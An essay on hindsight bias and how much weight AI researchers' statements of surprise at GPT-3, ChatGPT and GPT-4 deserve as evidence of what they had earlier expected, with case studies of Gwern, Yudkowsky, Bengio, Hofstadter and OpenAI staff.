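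Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. They also repeated the 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. This is the only repetition listed in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. But another entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also records two failures to reproduce the 1975 work. One of these, by Seda and colleagues (2025), was preregistered, meaning they fixed their plan before collecting data. They concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

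Many experiments have found hindsight bias. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Only 12 of the studies were unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower if researchers tended not to publish weak results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier analysed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. They called the effect small and found that it varied with how familiar people were with the task. Neither average necessarily applies to AI specialists.

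They also noticed an asymmetry in the results that suggested a cognitive rather than motivational cause. If they are right, a researcher who wrongly remembers having expected GPT-3 need not be vain or dishonest. Asking her to be candid wouldn't help much, because she would already be honestly reporting a memory that had changed.

A rough calculation shows how much a bias of this size could matter. Suppose that surprise is normally distributed and that people admit it when it passes a fixed threshold. If hindsight lowers everyone's surprise by 0.39 standard deviations, the share who admit it falls from 50% to 35% among people who had thought the event unlikely, and from 10% to about 5% among people who had thought it likely. If a speaker was equally likely to belong to either group, an admission of surprise then makes it 88% likely that they had thought the event unlikely, compared with 83%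 without the bias. But people who had expected the event have less to misremember, and if the bias leaves their rate at 10%, that probability is 78%.

Admissions of surprise therefore remain good evidence in either case. Suppose a colleague asks the researcher directly whether she was surprised, and she has to answer yes or no. If her memory were unbiased, a "no" would reduce the chance that she had thought the event unlikely from 50% to 36%. With the bias, the chance falls only to 41% or 42%, because some people who deny being surprised have forgotten that they were. So "I was surprised" deserves more weight than "I saw this coming", unless an older text supports the second claim.

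Hindsight bias may also explain a run of surprises in the same direction. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who underestimate how much an event has taught them may remember no past surprises and then be surprised often in the future. A researcher who forgets after each new model that it beat her estimate has no reason to raise her next one. She could be surprised six times in a row because she never noticed her errors, even if her framework would have let her correct them.

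### When an explanation becomes available

Foster and Keane recount that psychologists have disagreed about whether surprising outcomes protect people from hindsight bias. Some found that they reduce the bias, because the effort of making sense of them reminds people how little they had foreseen. Others found that surprising outcomes increase the bias, and still others found no effect.

Many of these findings can be reconciled if the effect depends on whether people find an explanation. In Pezzo's 2003 model, people try to make sense of an unexpected outcome. If they succeed, the outcome comes to seem foreseeable and they show hindsight bias. If they fail, they stay surprised and the bias doesn't appear. Nestler and Egloff reported in 2009 that people saw a highly surprising outcome as more inevitable when they could identify causes for it, and a 2012 review by Roese and Vohs reached a similar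 conclusion. There is less evidence for the process itself, because Pezzo did not directly measure whether people had made sense of the outcome.

The date of a reaction to AI therefore matters more than it would if fading memory were the only problem. One explanation for GPT-3, its scale, was available almost at once. A researcher who accepted it might have found the model astonishing on Monday and fairly predictable by Friday, without having forgotten anything in the ordinary sense. Her post from Monday is better evidence of what she had expected than an essay she wrote a month later, after the explanation had persuaded her.

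A late admission of surprise can also be strong evidence. Someone who writes years later that a result surprised her, although she now has a satisfying explanation for it, is reporting surprise when hindsight bias should be strongest. But the explanation may also have made her more surprised in retrospect, as it did the novice at the football game. A reader would have to know whether she understood at the time why the result mattered.

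### A felt expectation and a written one

Even a researcher who clearly recorded what she expected and remembers it well can react as though she had expected something else. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. His stated model of AI progress already implied that the kind of systems then appearing might well arrive, and his 2021 reply to Soares had allowed for AGI within five years, but seeing capable systems at first hand still affected him.

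The record suggests that Carlsmith's felt expectation lagged behind his written one, and that his reaction revealed the felt one. A reader who had only the reaction might conclude that his model had given such systems a low probability. Researchers who left no written model could have had the same lag, but nobody can check.

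## Reactions to GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or publicity campaign, and in June it began letting a limited number of people try the model. Reactions therefore came in two waves, first to the graphs in the paper and then, more loudly, to what people got the model to do. Alignment researchers took part in both, as did a few independent writers whose work they read closely.

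### When did Gwern write that he was surprised?

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a later sceptical essay about large language models, calls Gwern Branwen perhaps the best-known promoter of the idea that scaling should worry people. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern writes that GPT-3's vast increase in size did not bring diminishing returns, "to the surprise of most (including myself)". An online bibliography dates the whole essay to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out. If that date were right, the reaction would have been almost immediate.

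But Gwern probably wrote the sentence later. The essay began as a section of his newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020), where a link has since replaced it. He reported in *July 2020 News* (2020) that he had "considerably expanded" the essay. The introduction, which contains the sentence, also mentions that GPT-3 drew some public notice once people could try it, which he could not have written before June.

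In the same introduction, Gwern doubts that many organizations will change their approach to research because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. He is unlikely to have written this after May 2022, when he published a follow-up listing several organizations that had built their own versions of GPT-3. So he probably wrote the introduction between June 2020 and May 2022, and more likely near the start of that period, when the public notice was new.

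Even this range applies only to the introduction as a whole, not to every phrase in it. The introduction now links to AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, so he has edited it at least once since then, and he could have added "(including myself)" in any year. The follow-up, supposedly from May 2022, also contains later text, since it mentions LLaMA-1, which Meta released in February 2023. A web archive copy from the summer of 2020 would show whether the introduction and that phrase were already there. Without one, an analyst should record a range of dates and treat the delay as anything from a few weeks to two years.

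The uncertainty is less of a problem here because hindsight bias tends to make people forget they were surprised, and a writer known for promoting scaling gains little by adding later that it had surprised him. Deletions are a worse problem, since a page that contains no admission of surprise today may have contained one in 2020, and readers of the current version couldn't tell.

Further down the essay, Gwern makes a second, more specific admission that he had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). GPT-3 had 175 billion. The largest earlier language model had 17 billion, so he had foreseen most of the jump in size. Shortly before this passage, he says that OpenAI's music model Jukebox appeared "just weeks ago", which suggests he was writing in late May or June 2020, though he has also revised that part of the essay.

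He also mistakenly thought that the results of six recent large systems suggested that the gains from scale were starting to tail off, even though OpenAI had forecast in its scaling papers that they would continue. We can infer that in early 2020 he doubted whether going beyond 100 billion parameters would be worth the money. Because this doubt came from a separate assumption about how to interpret those six systems, it doesn't show that he had ruled out general abilities in simple networks.

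In the follow-up, Gwern mocked people who by then found it "boringly obvious" that larger models give better results. His own admitted doubts are evidence that this had not been obvious in May 2020, even to someone who took scaling seriously.

### Yudkowsky's victory and his surprise

In July 2020, people shared a demonstration in which GPT-3 apparently wrote a working app from a short description. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for that problem, and he claimed the case and the trend as a "substantial victory" of his model over Robin Hanson's. He asked whether Hanson disputed the direction of the update. Yudkowsky didn't say how large the update should be, or that he had expected such a demonstration in 2020.

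Fourteen months later, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky called the same trend unpleasantly surprising. In the sentence just before, he again claimed victory over Hanson, saying that reality had turned out "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the spectrum between them. He evidently saw no conflict between winning the argument and being surprised by the result.

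The two statements seem to concern different claims, which would make them compatible. The victory concerns *generality*, the claim that a single system can learn many tasks nobody built it for. In Hanson's picture, abilities accumulate from many small improvements, so one program that writes poems, apps and translations fits Yudkowsky's view better. The surprise concerns *architecture*, or how elaborate such a system has to be, and how fast it improves with computing power.

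He also revised a claim about self-improvement. He had argued to Hanson that AI could gain capability very fast by redesigning itself, with each version building a better one ("FOOM"). By September 2021 he could imagine developers scaling a system to human level or somewhat beyond without such self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had thought necessary. Fast gains could therefore come before any FOOM. He added that AI might then stay for a while at levels that are interesting but not superintelligent.

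"I was less wrong than Hanson" and "I didn't see this coming" could both be true even if they concern the same claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Yudkowsky had given a 10% probability to a simple network becoming this general by 2020, and Hanson had given it 1%. GPT-3 would then favour Yudkowsky's model by a likelihood ratio of 10, but the outcome would still carry 3.3 bits of surprisal for him.

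The idea of a single spectrum on which reality lies beyond Yudkowsky's end is harder to accept. This is arguably true for generality, but he moved away from what he had told Hanson about self-improvement, and a period in which AI stays below superintelligence seems closer to gradual progress than to his side of their debate. The growth of computing power also counts against his old position. Whether he was right overall depends on how much weight each claim gets, which he doesn't specify in either statement.

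How well GPT-3 supports Yudkowsky's view also depends on which rival view it is compared with. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a discussion held on 22 September 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy objected that he often cited GPT-3 in support of his view, although Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had predicted at the time that it would work. Christiano is an alignment researcher who expects AI to progress fairly smoothly, and Amodei led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for their views, and said that how well it worked was "more narrowly a prediction of those models than mine".

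This concession is probably the most informative of his three statements. He made it against his own side in an argument, so vanity can't explain it, and he named the people whose models did better. The evidence for Christiano's own expectation is less direct, because it comes from Cotra, a colleague, who reported it sixteen months after the event without quoting him or giving a probability.

Cotra's other evidence is stronger because it predates GPT-3. OpenAI had published scaling laws, equations that relate a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to its size, data and computing power. GPT-3's loss was roughly what the equations predicted, but Gwern calls its ability to learn tasks from examples "unpredicted". A person could therefore have forecast the loss almost exactly and still been astonished by the app.

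Yudkowsky then argued that such predictions deserve little credit. He compared betting that a trend will continue to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, because the bet usually wins a little but occasionally loses a lot. Suppose one theory gives a trend a 95% chance of continuing through the next model, and a rival theory gives it 70%. Each time the trend continues, the first theory gains 0.44 bits on its rival. If the trend breaks, the first theory loses 2.6 bits, which cancels the gains from nearly six successful predictions. But the trend had not broken at GPT-3, and a possible later loss (he had GPT-4 in mind) doesn't reduce what a theory has already gained.

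### A forecast beside a reaction

In the chat of early September 2021, an anonymous participant remarked that GPT would not kill everyone if developers just turned it up. Yudkowsky replied that systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero scale with more computing power. He said he would expect artificial general intelligence to look more like MuZero, because "GPT-3 doesn't scale". MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go, chess and video games without being given the rules, and it chooses its moves by searching through possible futures.

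The remark is puzzling because earlier in the chat Yudkowsky had been surprised by how fast simple systems scale. He was probably talking about two uses of computing power. Developers can use more of it to train a larger network, and GPT-3 was a striking example of how well that works. After training, MuZero can find better moves by searching for longer, while GPT-3 uses a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. In late 2021, the blogger nostalgebraist similarly compared GPT to the part of AlphaZero that makes quick intuitive judgments, without the slower search around it. If Yudkowsky had instead meant that training larger versions of GPT-3 would bring no gains, he would have contradicted himself within a few hours.

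On either reading, his forecast that the first artificial general intelligence would look something like MuZero is in some ways better evidence of what he believed than his surprise is. He made it when nobody knew what that system would look like, so hindsight could not have altered it, as it can alter a reaction. He also gave his reason, which shows what premise later events would have to test.

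Yudkowsky's remark about MuZero suggests that he had changed his mind about how much simple designs could do, but still thought GPT lacked something. His words "unpleasantly surprising" therefore probably don't mean that he now expected larger versions of GPT to reach human-level intelligence by themselves. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* supports this reading by reporting that he privately told its author that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could threaten humanity's existence.

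This forecast has no probability or date, and "more like MuZero" is vague enough that people could dispute whether it came true. A reasoning model, for example, is a language model, but it can use more computing power on a hard question by reasoning for longer. Yudkowsky's supporters could say that this was the missing ingredient, while his critics could say that GPT had scaled after all.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a more careful forecast about GPT-3. After the release, they graded a list of guesses that they dated to 21 March 2019, more than a year before the paper. They had correctly guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 and have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. They had wrongly guessed that it would handle images and that the public would not know of it until 2021. Readers can check each guess on a list like this without having to interpret the word "surprised".

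### People who were not very surprised

In late May 2020, within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called the model "just a bigger GPT-2" in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He worked in machine learning and had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, the previous model. He was not an alignment researcher, but many alignment researchers read the post and argued with it.

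One commenter asked him what his experience would have led him to predict, in advance, about a model with 175 billion parameters. The commenter added that if he had no clear answer, his review was only hindsight bias. He replied that he would have extended the trend from earlier models to predict better results on language tasks, and that he would have expected models given extra training on a specific task to still beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on most tests. The commenter was not satisfied, and took this to mean that he found the paper unsurprising because he had hardly predicted anything.

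The commenter had a point, since "existing trends will continue" is compatible with a wide range of results on any particular test. But nostalgebraist also had a reason for being unimpressed that doesn't depend on hindsight. He had already seen GPT-2 display broad knowledge and pick up subtle hints in a prompt, and he thought the new tests measured this ability badly. If so, what others found surprising in 2020 had impressed him a year earlier, and we would miss that update if we looked only at reactions to GPT-3.

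The commenter and nostalgebraist also interpreted the same graphs differently. The commenter saw sudden jumps in ability at the largest model size, which nostalgebraist considered noise. He thought the gains from showing the model examples had mostly levelled off on many tests. To judge whether someone expected a result, one sometimes has to establish first what they thought the result was.

His reaction to Codex, the version of GPT that OpenAI trained on code and released in 2021, was similar. He wrote that he hadn't updated much on it, partly because an earlier paper had shown something comparable, and that it was roughly what he would have expected from GPT extended to code. He wrote this after Codex came out, so the expectation is recollected, and it is also vague. His post *larger language models may disappoint you* is more useful because it makes predictions. It predicts that larger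 models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not, and that "little will come of" their gains in abstract reasoning. Extending a trend would not have made that a safe prediction. Reasoning models have since made it look much too pessimistic, although their gains came from a different kind of training as well as from size.

Richard Ngo also played down GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but it did move him toward thinking that getting good at predicting text would not be enough to produce general intelligence. In the comments under his own post about how training environments shape AI, he argued that GPT-3 did well at language without, arguably, being able to reason. He called this the same type of evidence as the success of Deep Blue at chess or AlphaGo at Go, though significantly weaker. People had once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best chess players,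 until Deep Blue did it without any.

A more capable model thus made him *less* confident that this path led to general intelligence. The inference assumes that GPT-3 couldn't reason, which he marked as arguable. We can conclude from his comment that he didn't see GPT-3 as a large step towards general intelligence, but not that he had expected it to do so well. His comparison would make most sense to someone who had once thought that fluent language required reasoning.

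Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, broadly endorsed Ngo's view in the same thread but was less sure of its premise, as he was not willing to claim that further scaling would fail to produce reasoning. In an opinion he drafted for the newsletter soon after the paper came out, he had called GPT-3 a "powerful demonstration" of a hypothesis he had long heard people suggest quietly, that ordinary training on sufficiently varied tasks could lead to general reasoning.

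The arithmetic results struck Shah most. Given some examples, models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got more than half right, and the largest got all of them, along with over 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had probably not just memorized the answers. Shah still wondered why it needed as many as 50 examples to identify the task as addition.

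Shah never said that he was surprised. He had known of the hypothesis but hadn't seen anybody demonstrate it so clearly, which is compatible with his having thought it 20% or 60% likely. His response is good evidence of which hypothesis he thought GPT-3 supported, but not of how likely he had thought it was.

Another LessWrong commenter, who had already put the chance of artificial general intelligence within 20 years at perhaps 20%, felt a surge of alarm at GPT-3 that the end might be near, but updated only slightly. On reflection, they thought the alarm was mostly unwarranted because GPT-3 was roughly what they would have expected. They wrote that if they now had to shorten their timelines, they had made a mistake a year earlier when they first evaluated GPT-2. If they had posted only the alarm, a reader would have inferred a much lower expectation than the one they reported.

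### How little the reactions concern alignment

The table compares the main statements by what a reader can and can't infer from each.

| Statement | Delay | Object | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, late May 2020 | Days | Learning from examples, which he found unimpressive | He had already rated GPT-2 highly | That he had predicted GPT-3's results |
| Shah, soon after the paper | Days or weeks | General reasoning from ordinary training | He had not seen so clear a demonstration before | That he had thought it improbable |
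| Gwern, probably 2020 | Weeks, or up to two years | Continued gains from size | He had thought that the gains were tailing off | That he had ruled out general abilities in simple networks |
| Yudkowsky, July 2020 | One to two months | Generality | He thought his model had favoured it more than Hanson's | That he had expected it by 2020 |
| Ngo, summer 2020 | One to three months | Fluent language, arguably without reasoning | He did not see GPT-3 as a large step towards general intelligence | That he had expected such fluency |
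| Yudkowsky, early September 2021 | Just over fifteen months | Simple architecture; speed of scaling | He had expected more elaborate designs | That his framework required them |
| Yudkowsky, 22 September 2021 | Nearly sixteen months | How well GPT-3 worked | He thought Christiano's and Amodei's models had predicted it better | What probability any of them had given it |

Nearly all of these statements are about what GPT-3 could do, how simple its design was, or how much further the same approach would go. They can help test what a framework implied about the path to advanced AI, but they can't be used to estimate how the field as a whole reacted, because they don't come from a fixed list of researchers.

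Few of them bear on how hard it is to align such systems. Yudkowsky considered whether a longer period below superintelligence might be useful, and said only that it was "not clear that this helps anything". His pessimism about alignment in that conversation rests on other arguments, such as his doubt that good behaviour trained into a weak system will survive in a much stronger one. GPT-3 was too weak to test that. (Whether its apparent grasp of human values contradicted older arguments became a separate dispute, which people conducted mostly by rereading the old texts.)

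Shah came closest to drawing a conclusion about alignment itself. He thought GPT-3 gave some support to worries about inner alignment, the danger that a network trained for one goal comes to pursue another. Those worries assume that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. He added that GPT-3 was evidence of networks learning to reason in general, not of networks learning to search for ways to achieve their own goals.

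*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes another reaction, posted on 16 July 2021 by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at Anthropic. He wrote that "prosaic alignment might be the only kind we get", and that the deadline might be very early. Prosaic alignment means aligning systems built with roughly today's methods, without waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence. His phrase "now it looks like" implies that he had once expected more time or a different kind of AI. He didn't say whether prosaic alignment had turned out to be harder or easier than he had thought.

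## Reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT could surprise people in at least three ways: by what it could do, by how many people used it, and by how well training on human feedback had taught it to follow instructions. Each surprise contradicts a different earlier belief. The first belief is about how AI develops, and the second is about the public. The third is closest to alignment because it is about how easily developers can get a model to do what people ask.

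Most people encountered all three at once, in the same chat window, but OpenAI's staff had worked with the underlying models for months before anyone else could chat with one.

### What ChatGPT's makers had not expected

Three months after ChatGPT's launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people at OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. All four expressed surprise at its reception. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, was surprised by how much people used it. John Schulman, a cofounder, had expected it to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". Liam Fedus, a scientist, had thought it unlikely to succeed because so many earlier chatbots had failed, although a private trial had given him some confidence. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, still couldn't explain why it had spread: "Like, honestly, we don't understand."

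Schulman and Leike were much less surprised by ChatGPT itself than by the public's response to it. Schulman said that its scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors. Leike called it "not a fundamentally more capable model" and pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. His surprise therefore shows that he had misjudged how the public would respond, and is not evidence that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him.

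But their calm doesn't show that they had predicted those abilities either. Agarwal remarked that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising the models can be to outsiders. A February 2023 Khaleej Times article, *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reports that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Any astonishment they felt probably came earlier, when they first tried GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so that is the period to search for their reactions.

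OpenAI's actions before and after the launch support its staff's accounts of their surprise at ChatGPT's success, though a company might enjoy telling the story of an accidental hit. It released ChatGPT without fanfare as a "research preview". Within two months the service had more than 30 million users and, according to Khaleej Times, frequent outages because it ran out of processing power. If OpenAI had expected such demand, it would probably have reserved more computers, though a chip shortage could also have caused the outages. Low expectations were also reasonable at the time, because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica, after three days.

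There is less evidence of what researchers expected from human feedback. OpenAI had people compare the model's responses, then trained it to produce the kind they preferred. Fedus said that the team had added some conversational data to the training method for the older InstructGPT, and that "as it turned out" this had a big positive effect, which suggests he hadn't been sure it would. Agarwal said that the model had "just automatically learned" to refuse many requests. Leike said that the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged in training because raters ranked it highly, though nobody had explicitly put it in.

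Leike also called it "amazing progress" that ChatGPT was more aligned with what people wanted from it, and he suspected that this was what the public had noticed. Someone who had expected the result could still praise it this way. InstructGPT had come out in January 2022, so anyone following the field had ten months to learn that the method worked. An alignment researcher who was first amazed by it in December may simply have overlooked InstructGPT. What a framework's supporters wrote in early 2022 would be better evidence of whether the framework had implied that human feedback would fail on models of this size.

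The four also mentioned smaller things they had or hadn't foreseen. Leike and Agarwal had known that users would find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Schulman "underestimated" how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and he thought better choices of training data could have lessened the problem. His admission is believable because it concerns a flaw in his own team's work.

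### Yudkowsky before and after GPT-4

In February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4 came out, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky whether ChatGPT was a big leap. In the *Full Transcript*, he answered that GPT-3 had been the big leap and that ChatGPT was a commercialization of it. He had heard only rumours about GPT-4, "which, who knows?" He hoped that the technology would stop improving with "this or the next generation" and that a ten-year lull would follow, but he said he was not predicting this. He thought some of the money flowing into AI would probably achieve something, but he did not say whether it would do so through larger language models.

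Eliezer Yudkowsky gave another podcast interview at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release and a day after *Time* published his article calling for a moratorium on further large training runs. He said that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had thought the paradigm would scale. He seems to have meant the paradigm of training ever larger networks to predict text.

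The remark implies that he had believed in some sort of ceiling on what this approach could do. "A bit" means that he underestimated it only slightly, and "in some ways" limits the error to certain abilities, which he didn't name. He gave no probability, and someone who had put the chance of passing that level at 40% (1.3 bits of surprisal) could have made the same remark as someone who had put it at 10% (3.3 bits). He gave no date either. Because his belief was about how far one method would go, he could have been wrong about it and still have expected equally capable AI in 2023 from some other method.

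He probably had a ceiling in mind before he saw GPT-4, since he had said in September 2021 that "GPT-3 doesn't scale." He also said "who knows?" a month before seeing GPT-4, which could mean that he had no such expectation yet, but the 2021 remark makes that less likely. We can't tell from these remarks where he had put the ceiling.

His wording had also become milder. In 2021 he had called the power of simple architectures "very unpleasantly surprising". If he uses such words consistently, GPT-4 surprised him less than the earlier results, perhaps because he had raised his expectations. The comparison is rough because he typed one remark in a long technical discussion and spoke the other in passing.

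Researchers who set too low a ceiling on what language models can do can be proved wrong by a better model, but those who set it too high can't be proved wrong until progress stops. Suppose that in 2022 half of all researchers had set their ceilings too low and the other half too high. GPT-4 would have surprised only people in the first half, so a collection of reactions would make the field look more pessimistic about language models than it was.

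Yudkowsky used his uncertainty to argue against waiting. He said it had been very hard to predict how fast these systems gain abilities, and that he didn't know what GPT-5 would be like. The only probability he gave in this passage was a better than even chance that GPT-5 would not end the world, and readers can't infer from it what he had expected of GPT-4.

### Bengio's delayed surprise

Bengio had spent his career on neural networks and had not worked on alignment before 2023. His phrase "giant leap", from the Senate hearing in July of that year, does not specify what surprised him, but *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) does. He wrote that the scientific method behind the new systems was "not in itself revolutionary", but that he and many others had not expected AI to become so much more capable when developers combined this method with enormous amounts of data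 and computing power. So his surprise was not about ChatGPT's popularity or any new scientific idea.

Two accounts differ slightly on when Yoshua Bengio became surprised. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, followed by a winter and much of a spring in which he adjusted to it. In his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio remembers that his immediate reaction was to look for the model's failures. He found some incoherent answers, which suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two, he came to think that such systems had largely mastered language, which was "completely unexpected".

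If the essay is right, his statements from the first week of December 2022 would have shown that he was unimpressed. People can therefore react before they know what a system can do. Readers could see GPT-3's arithmetic scores in its paper on the first day, but judging ChatGPT took weeks of conversation. For a system like ChatGPT, it makes sense to collect reactions over two or three months and to record how long each person had used it.

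Bengio describes his earlier timeline less precisely than his surprise. The summary of his testimony says that he and other leading scientists had thought human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away". Later in the same document, he puts his previous estimate "somewhere between a few decades and a century". His August essay says "decades to centuries". All three versions agree that he hadn't expected human-level AI within about twenty years, which is the reliable part of his recollection. It is unclear whether the upper end was one century or several, and he may not know himself.

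Older sources support the part on which the versions agree. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a January 2016 forum post, reports that Bengio believed advanced AI was far from imminent. In an interview with Ford in the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he said it was impossible to tell how many more breakthroughs human-level AI would need, and he refused to give a date. So he had been sceptical about the near future, as he later said, but in 2023 he remembered an estimate that he had declined to give in 2018.

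Despite his surprise, Bengio continued to believe that deep learning lacked something essential for reasoning. He said in *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason* that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". By early April 2023, Bengio and Hu had conceded in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that scaling "seems to work really well", but they still held that such systems do not think the way humans do. In July he told the Senate that he and Yann LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were missing, whereas Geoffrey Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients.

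Bengio had therefore given up an auxiliary assumption about how far language models could get without the missing piece, but kept his belief that a piece was missing, which was closer to the core of his framework. ChatGPT and GPT-4 don't fully explain the large change in his timeline. When he explained in August why he now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, he also mentioned that he had spent over two years developing a way to train large networks that might supply the reasoning they lacked. A colleague who was just as surprised by ChatGPT, but had no such project, would have had less reason to change their timeline as much.

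### Hofstadter's hundreds of years

Hofstadter, who has never worked on alignment, at first seems to be the clearest case. His remark about "hundreds of years" in Planned Obsolescence reads as if, when ChatGPT appeared, he still expected a machine anything like a human mind to be centuries away.

The longer excerpts in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* correct this impression. Hofstadter was describing what he had thought when he began studying the mind around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He added that certain systems had given him pause perhaps twenty years before the interview, and that AI had then begun to reach supposedly unreachable goals faster and faster. His examples were chess, Go, translation, answers to difficult questions, and poetry. This whole acceleration surprised him, and ChatGPT was only the latest part of it.

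In the comments below the excerpts, Gwern added that Hofstadter had voiced such fears in private for at least a decade, beginning around the time of Deep Blue's victory at chess. Some of this private material is in a 2019 book by his former student Melanie Mitchell, published three years before ChatGPT. In public, Hofstadter had kept dismissing deep learning. Gwern found the interview so different from Hofstadter's article in *The Atlantic* a week earlier that he briefly wondered whether the interview was fake.

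Calculating Hofstadter's surprisal at ChatGPT from the phrase "hundreds of years" would therefore give far too high a figure. Relying on his public articles would also lead to an overestimate. By 2022 he was privately worried, though his published views did not yet reflect this, and the new models seem to have settled a doubt he had had for years.

Hofstadter did mention one surprise that bears on his theory. Language models are feed-forward, meaning signals pass through the network in only one direction, and he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. His books *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *I Am a Strange Loop* trace the self to loops in which a system refers back to itself, so this expectation probably came from his theory. But several commenters objected that a chatbot does contain a loop, because it adds each word it produces to its input and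 runs the whole text through the network again. If that loop is enough for his theory, he was wrong about how language models work, and his surprise isn't evidence against the theory.

### When surprise serves an argument

Many of the best-known statements of 2023 came from people who wanted governments or companies to act. In April, Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed an open letter asking developers to slow down work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He cited an "unexpected acceleration" and added that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. When a WNYC Studios interviewer asked what had motivated the letter, he again began with the "unexpected and rapid rise" of these systems' abilities. He then repeated his surprise at a Senate hearing subtitled "Principles for Regulation" (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*,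 2023).

Surprise is useful in arguing for early preparation, because experts who didn't foresee the last leap may not foresee the next one. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports that Bengio followed his sentence about the giant leap with "The shorter timeline is more worrisome." Both sentences closely match his post *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, published the same day, so he had prepared them. He may have been sincere, but the testimony and the post count as one piece of evidence about what he had expected, however often people quote them.

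Campaigning could make a statement of surprise weaker evidence that the speaker had thought the event unlikely. The Bayesian example used invented rates, in which 50% of people who had thought an event unlikely would express surprise, compared with 10% of those who had thought it likely. Suppose campaigning raises these rates to 70% and 30%, because campaigners speak more often and have a reason to stress how unexpected the event was. With even prior odds, the probability that someone who expresses surprise had thought the event unlikely then falls from 83% to 70%.

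The usual reply is that admitting surprise is embarrassing, especially for someone with a reputation for foresight. Suppose a well-known forecaster has nothing to campaign for. Embarrassment might halve the chance that they admit surprise at an event they thought unlikely, to 25%. It might cut the chance that they claim surprise at an event they expected to 2%, since hardly anyone confesses to an error they didn't make. If the forecaster was equally likely to have held either view, an admission would make it 93% likely that they had thought the event unlikely. It is plausible both that campaigning leads people to exaggerate their surprise and that embarrassment discourages them from admitting it, and the same person can feel both pressures. When Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone "a bit" past his ceiling, he was campaigning for a moratorium, but he was also conceding an error in a field where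 he is famous for his predictions. If he had only wanted to alarm his listeners, he would probably have left out "a bit".

Bengio wrote in his August essay that it is difficult to accept having been wrong, "for ourselves and in the eyes of others". The admission did little damage to his credibility as a forecaster, because he had refused in 2018 to name a date and now shared the error with "many others". He wrote more about the pain of thinking that one's life's work might do great harm. That pain is a reason to believe that his concern was genuine, but it is weaker evidence of how probable he had once thought a system like ChatGPT was.

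Actions that require a sacrifice can mislead in the same way. Matuschak notes in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* that Hinton left Google in April 2023 so that he could speak openly about the dangers of AI. People don't usually give up such a post for a view they don't hold, so his resignation is strong evidence that he was worried. But he could have resigned over a danger he had long expected. An action taken before the event, such as OpenAI's quiet launch, is better evidence of an earlier expectation, because whoever took it was relying on that expectation.

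People who speak privately have no public audience to persuade, but they may have other motives. Some of the ML academics who confided their surprise to the grantmaker at Planned Obsolescence may have hoped for a grant and known that she worried about fast progress. Their accounts are more credible because many of them named GPT-4's programming and reasoning, and an academic who only wanted to please her could have said something vaguer. Details are most convincing when they don't suit the speaker's case, such as Bengio's recollection that he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes.

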